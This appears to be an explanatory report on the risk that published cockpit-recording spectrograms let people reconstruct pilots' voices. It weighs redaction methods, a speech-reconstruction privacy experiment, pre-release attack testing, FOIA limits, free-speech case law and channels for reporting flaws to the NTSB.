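| Step before release | Harm it prevents | Scrutiny it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold every spectrogram | All recovery of speech from charts | Nobody outside can check a measurement or find a missed sound |
| Publish measured values only | Nearly all, if they describe a single tone | Readers must trust that the investigator measured the right sound |
| Show a narrow band | Most, if the band is well above the main speech range | Sounds outside the band disappear |
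| Coarsen time or frequency | Depends on how coarse the chart becomes | Short sounds vanish and neighbouring tones merge |
| Remove speech first | Most, if the removal is complete | Sounds that occurred during speech may go too |
| Admit vetted experts | Public release of the voices | The public must trust the experts and whoever chose them |
| Attempt a reconstruction | None directly, but it exposes unsafe charts | None, apart from a short delay |

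Withholding every spectrogram is hard to justify when a strip or a list of values would be enough. An agency can reasonably withhold one when the sound it shows overlaps speech completely, such as a knock that nobody can separate from the voices around it.

An engineer can remove speech from the chart in two ways. The safer but cruder way is to blank every column in which somebody is talking. Each column draws on a window of sound, so the engineer must also blank the columns just before and after the speech. If each window is 40 milliseconds long and centred on its column, that means about 20 milliseconds on either side. In an emergency the crew may talk so much that little of the chart survives. The other way is to use software that separates voices from background noise. This preserves the tone throughout but can leave traces of the voices, from which a trained model may be able to reconstruct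 speech.

Vetted access fits the law well, since section 1114(c) forbids public disclosure and the NTSB already lets the parties' representatives hear recordings under nondisclosure agreements. The NTSB could also admit an acoustics specialist with no tie to the airline, the manufacturer or the union, and publish that person's signed opinion of the measurements. Readers would get a second opinion but still could not check the measurements for themselves.

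### How coarse a record has to be

An experiment with office microphones gives some idea of how much detail is needed to reconstruct speech. Motion sensors often switch off the lights when people sit still, so Chae and Son (2026), in *From Sound to Occupancy*, tested a device that detects people by the sound of their typing, coughs and page turns. It converts each second of sound into a short list of numbers and sends only those to a server. The researchers then attacked their own design, assuming that somebody had broken into the server and knew how the device worked.

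They trained a network to turn the numbers back into a mel spectrogram, ran 60 rounds of Griffin-Lim to get sound, and gave the sound to Whisper, a speech recogniser. The test used 200 recordings of people reading audiobooks, none of whom the network had heard before. The score was the share of the original words that Whisper recovered in the right order:

$$R=\frac{\sum_u \mathrm{LCS}(w_u,\hat w_u)}{\sum_u |w_u|}$$

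Here $w_u$ is the true list of words in recording $u$, $\hat w_u$ is Whisper's list, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score ignores extra words because Whisper produces long, false transcripts when the speech is too unclear to transcribe. A long false transcript will contain a few correct words by chance, so a score near 1 per cent means that Whisper recognized almost none of the speech.

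In a separate attack, they tried to recognise which of 40 known people was speaking. The last column below shows how useful each kind of data is on real office recordings, measured as the chance that the system scores a second with a human-made sound higher than a second without one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What an attacker gets | Numbers per second | Words recovered | Speaker identified | Detection |
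|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel spectrogram, 100 columns a second | 6,400 | 94.3% | 98.2% | Not reported |
| Average and spread of each band, once a second | 128 | 0.8% | 97.8% | 0.682 |
| Loudness outline only | 80 | 0.9% | 22.4% | 0.621 |
| Learned summary, 32 numbers | 32 | 0.7% | 68.6% | 0.869 |
| Learned summary, 8 numbers | 8 | 0.1% | 46.6% | 0.859 |
| Probabilities of 16 kinds of sound | 16 | 0.1% | 37.5% | 0.874 |

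The learned summaries and the probabilities in the table come from versions that first subtract each room's background noise. The probabilities also come from a version trained against a second network that tried to identify the speaker.

Whisper recovered 94.5 per cent of the words from the clean recordings, so the detailed spectrogram lost almost nothing. The same attack failed on a list of numbers given once a second. The list could still reveal who was speaking, because the pitch and character of a voice stay fairly steady for a whole sentence and remain after averaging. This is a greater concern for tip line recordings than for cockpit recordings.

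The simplest protection in this experiment was to send only what the task needed. The 16 probabilities worked as well for detecting human sounds as the fuller summary they came from, and revealed less about the speaker. Publishing a list of tone frequencies follows the same principle.

Protecting one piece of information could also expose another. When the researchers trained the eight-number version to hide the speaker's identity, correct identifications fell from 46.6 to 33.6 per cent, but an attacker's correct guesses of the speaker's sex rose from 66.7 to 85.5 per cent. Detection also got worse. An agency therefore has to test separately for each harm it cares about.

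Chae and Son warn that their results show only that their own decoder and recogniser failed. They tested nothing between 100 columns a second and one list a second, so the experiment does not show whether ten columns a second would be safe. One reading a second could show whether the ringing tone followed the engine's speed, but it would blur when the tone began.

### Trying the attack first

McElhone's ten minutes suggest that a first attempt at reconstruction costs very little. The Census Bureau set a precedent when it attacked its own tables. An agency could run most of the test without touching a secret recording:

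1. Volunteers read scripted phrases over cockpit and engine noise.
2. An engineer makes a chart of that recording, using the settings planned for the real exhibit, and saves it in the final PDF.
3. A tester who does not know the script gets only the PDF and tries to recover the speech with any available tool, including a neural vocoder.
4. Listeners who have not seen the script write down what they hear, and the agency counts the correct words.
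5. The tester repeats the attempt on a stretch that contains noise but no speech. Any words that listeners report there came from the software or from their own expectations.

Once a set of chart settings has passed testing, investigators can reuse it. This partly answers the complaint that staff would have to test every chart to know whether it was lawful. Somebody should still try to reconstruct audio from the real exhibit before release, because an unusually loud voice or a quiet cockpit could change the result. This should happen in the NTSB's recorder laboratory, on a computer with no internet connection. A successful attempt would create audio as sensitive as the original, and uploading the exhibit to an online AI service would give it to an outside company.

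If an agency tests a file by trying to reconstruct the original from it, a single success is enough to stop publication. A failure is weaker evidence, because it shows only that those testers couldn't do it with the tools they had. But the test would have caught the Flight 2976 exhibit. The NTSB's spokesperson told CNN, in a story that KRDO carried, that the agency was checking its files "now that we understand the possibility of a digital recreation", so it can no longer say it didn't know the risk if it skips the test.

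### Why random noise suits tables better

Differential privacy is a way to publish statistics with enough random error to hide any one person's contribution. It was the basis of the errors that the Census Bureau added to its 2020 tables. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two versions of a database that differ in one person's record, and let $M$ be the program that adds the noise and publishes the result. The program meets the standard if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

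$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less the result can depend on that one record. One person can change a count by at most one, so a publisher who chooses $\varepsilon=0.5$ can meet the standard with an average error of two people. That error hardly affects the count for a town of 10,000, but it can ruin the count for a block with three residents. The values of $\varepsilon$ add up across releases, so the publisher can limit what somebody learns by combining releases. None of this works well for a single cockpit recording, because it covers one flight with two or three speakers and lacks the many other records that help obscure one resident's in a town count. A pilot's voice affects thousands of points in a spectrogram, and noise strong enough to hide any voice that might have been there would usually hide the ringing too.

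### How FOIA limits withholding

An agency that responds to a leak by withholding every chart may violate FOIA. The act requires it to release "any reasonably segregable portion" of a requested record after deleting the exempt parts. The D.C. Circuit held in *Mead Data Central v. Department of the Air Force* (1977) that an agency may withhold non-exempt material only if it is "inextricably intertwined" with exempt material.

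A spectrogram is easy to divide because the ringing and most of the speech occupy different rows. A requester could ask for the existing Flight 2976 chart with everything below 6,250 hertz removed. The NTSB could argue that every row is "part" of a cockpit recording, but that argument is weak for a strip from which nobody can recover speech. The requester probably could not demand a new graph of the tone, because FOIA does not require agencies to create records. But if an investigator had already saved the measurements in a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet would itself be a record.

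Since 2016, agencies have also had to show that they can reasonably foresee harm from a disclosure before relying on most exemptions. In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021), the D.C. Circuit required a "focused and concrete demonstration" of that harm. A vague fear that AI might someday extract something would hardly meet that standard, but a test that reconstructed protected material from the chart could. If the test recovered nothing protected, the agency would have a reason to release the chart.

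The second duty does not apply where another law prohibits disclosure, so if a full spectrogram is part of a recording, the NTSB can withhold it without proving harm. The agency would find it much harder to withhold an engine speed or the written findings of a sound study. Both duties begin only when someone makes a request, so the agency can still leave a chart out of the docket and wait to see whether anyone asks for it.

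The NTSB must also publish data under the OPEN Government Data Act, a 2018 law that treats government information as an asset for the public to use. The agency's *Open Data Plan* implements that law, which requires the White House budget office to consider whether data that is harmless alone becomes risky when combined with other information. This requirement addresses that risk, known as the mosaic effect, better than the problem in the UPS case, where one exhibit was enough. The NTSB could still use the same review to check whether anyone could reconstruct the original data from a single file.

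### Once copies exist

Closing the UPS docket kept some people from getting the exhibit, including anyone who might have made a clearer reconstruction, but it had no effect on people who had already downloaded it. It also drew more attention to the clips, as any dramatic closure would.

A better response to a single bad exhibit is to withdraw that file, leave its title in the docket with a dated note so readers can see that something has changed, and post a safer chart as soon as possible. Would-be attackers could learn from the note which file to look for, but in May 2026 they already knew. If the agency finds an unsafe chart before the public does, it might reasonably withhold the details until it has checked similar files.

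Homendy's requests to platforms had no special legal force. Works by federal employees have no copyright in the United States, so the NTSB could not use the copyright notices that get songs and films removed. Since 19 May 2026, the first day of the UPS hearing, the Take It Down Act has given platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images posted without consent, but the Act does not cover cockpit voices.

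Officials may ask a platform to remove a post, but the Supreme Court confirmed in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that they cannot use threats to coerce a private company into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. The NTSB has no power to regulate social media, so its requests are easier to defend as lawful, but platforms can also ignore them more easily.

Requests to remove clips can still help. A relative is more likely to come across a clip in a social media feed than to search for it, and removing popular posts makes such encounters less likely. The requests succeed if fewer people hear the audio by accident, even if determined listeners can always find another copy.

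### Charts that become readable later

A chart can be safe because the speech is no longer in it or because nobody yet knows how to extract the speech, but only the first kind of safety is permanent. If two different sentences would produce exactly the same published numbers, even better software could not determine which one the pilot spoke. A list of frequencies for a steady tone comes close to being permanently safe.

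A small or blurry spectrogram of the whole speech range may protect the recording only temporarily. Future software could read damaged images more accurately, estimate phase better, or use the transcript and public recordings of the pilots to fill in what is missing. Some of the reconstructed audio would be invented, but it might contain more of the real sound than anyone can recover today.

Chae and Son's failed attacks, for example, used 128 numbers a second, or 1,024 bits at one byte each. The linguist Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that people convey only about 39 bits of information a second when they speak, so the data had room for the words many times over. Averaging over a whole second may still have destroyed the words, but the file's size does not prove that it did.

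The NTSB has posted its new dockets online since 2009, and people can save a chart now and wait for better tools. If a review of old dockets clears every file that current software cannot reverse, investigators will have to repeat it as the software improves. They could reduce that work by sorting charts by content. Charts that show most frequencies between about 300 and 3,000 hertz, with many columns a second, deserve attention first. Low-frequency charts like those from American Airlines Flight 587 can stay online unless a test finds speech in them.

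The agency could replace the images of the risky charts and keep the measurements and the investigator's conclusions. This would protect people whose recordings nobody has yet thought to look for, though it would not affect copies already made. It would also withhold much less from the public than closing the dockets again.

### Whether republication could be a crime

Two Supreme Court cases make it difficult to punish people for sharing the Flight 2976 clips. The more similar one is *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989). B.J.F. told a Florida sheriff's department that a stranger had robbed and sexually assaulted her. The department put a report with her full name in its pressroom. A trainee reporter copied it, and The Florida Star printed the name, against the paper's own policy and a state law. A jury awarded B.J.F. $100,000.

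The Supreme Court overturned the award by six votes to three. It held that when a newspaper lawfully obtains truthful information on a matter of public significance, the state may punish publication only through a narrowly drawn rule that serves "a state interest of the highest order". The justices reasoned that a government that holds sensitive information can protect it better by not releasing it than by punishing publication. Signs in the pressroom had warned that such names were not public, but they did not make the reporter's access unlawful.

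The NTSB likewise put the spectrogram where anyone could read it. But the sheriff's department released the name itself, while the NTSB released an image that somebody had to process to recover the voices. A prosecutor could argue that the NTSB never disclosed the voices, so nobody obtained them from the agency. That argument is weak if ordinary software could recover them, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that publishing the spectrogram disclosed part of the recording.

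*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) went further, because the recording in that case was made illegally. During a pay dispute at a Pennsylvania school district, an unknown person intercepted a phone call between two teachers' union officials, one of whom talked about blowing off the front porches of school board members' homes. A radio host, Frederick Vopper, later played the tape, although federal law barred anyone from disclosing a call they had reason to know was illegally intercepted. The Court held, six to three, that the First Amendment protected Vopper, who had taken no part in the interception and had broadcast something of public concern.

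People who shared the cockpit clips seem to be in a stronger position than Vopper, since no known crime produced their audio. But two of the six justices in the majority, Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor, joined a narrower opinion that stressed the threat of violence and the speakers' limited claim to privacy. Pilots speaking in the last moments of their lives have a much better claim to privacy. The transcript had also already made the words public, so a court might decide that the voices added little of public concern.

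Even so, a general ban on republishing audio derived from an official exhibit would probably fail. Congress would have a better chance with a narrow law that let families demand the removal of a dead crew member's voice, though *Florida Star* would still be a serious obstacle. Someone who posted invented dialogue as the real recording could rely less on either case, because both concerned truthful information.

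### Telling the agency first

Scott Manley told NPR, in the story that Michigan Public carried, that in hindsight he could have notified the NTSB instead of speculating in public. If he had written to the agency on 20 May, staff could have tested the exhibit and replaced it that day, perhaps before many people knew what it contained. They would still have had to check older dockets, but without many other people searching the same files. The agency might not have needed to close thousands of dockets.

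That depends on somebody at the agency reading the message and believing it. Since 2020 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has required civilian federal agencies to publish a policy for receiving reports of security flaws. These policies mainly cover faults in websites and other computer systems. A PDF that opens as intended but reveals a voice may not fit the reporting form, and the technician who receives the report may not have the authority to withdraw an exhibit.

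A useful channel would let people report problems with documents to someone who can remove a file within hours. The agency would promise not to take action against people who test a published exhibit in good faith and keep the result private. A report would need to give the file's location and describe the problem. It should not include recovered speech unless the agency asks for it and offers a secure way to send it.

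An agency could use private reporting to hide an embarrassing mistake. Security researchers usually deal with this by setting a deadline, after which they publish. For a public exhibit the deadline should be short, since anyone can download the file in the meantime. Once the agency has removed the file, whoever found the flaw can explain what type it is without posting the audio. Silence would have made less sense if the NTSB had ignored a warning for weeks, since other agencies might have been making the same mistake.

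### Changes since May 2026

The NTSB has not announced which safeguards, if any, it adopted after reviewing its files. None of the headlines on its news page from late August to 17 November mentions dockets or sound charts. NTSB's *DRAFT Fiscal Years 2026–2030 Strategic Plan* (2026), which lists transparency on its cover, dates from 12 May, a week before the hearing, so it cannot be a response to the reconstruction.

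After the September crash in Miami, the NTSB said a group would meet at its Washington headquarters to review the cockpit recording and produce a written transcript. The agency already followed that procedure before May, so its next sound spectrum study will be better evidence of whether its practice has changed.

No bill in Congress, FAA rule or pilots' union proposal on reconstructed cockpit audio was publicly known by early December 2026. Congress last renewed the NTSB's authority in 2024, through fiscal year 2028. The next renewal would be a natural time to define "recording". If Congress included charts from which people can recover speech, it could also state explicitly that the Board may publish an engine speed or the frequency of a tone.
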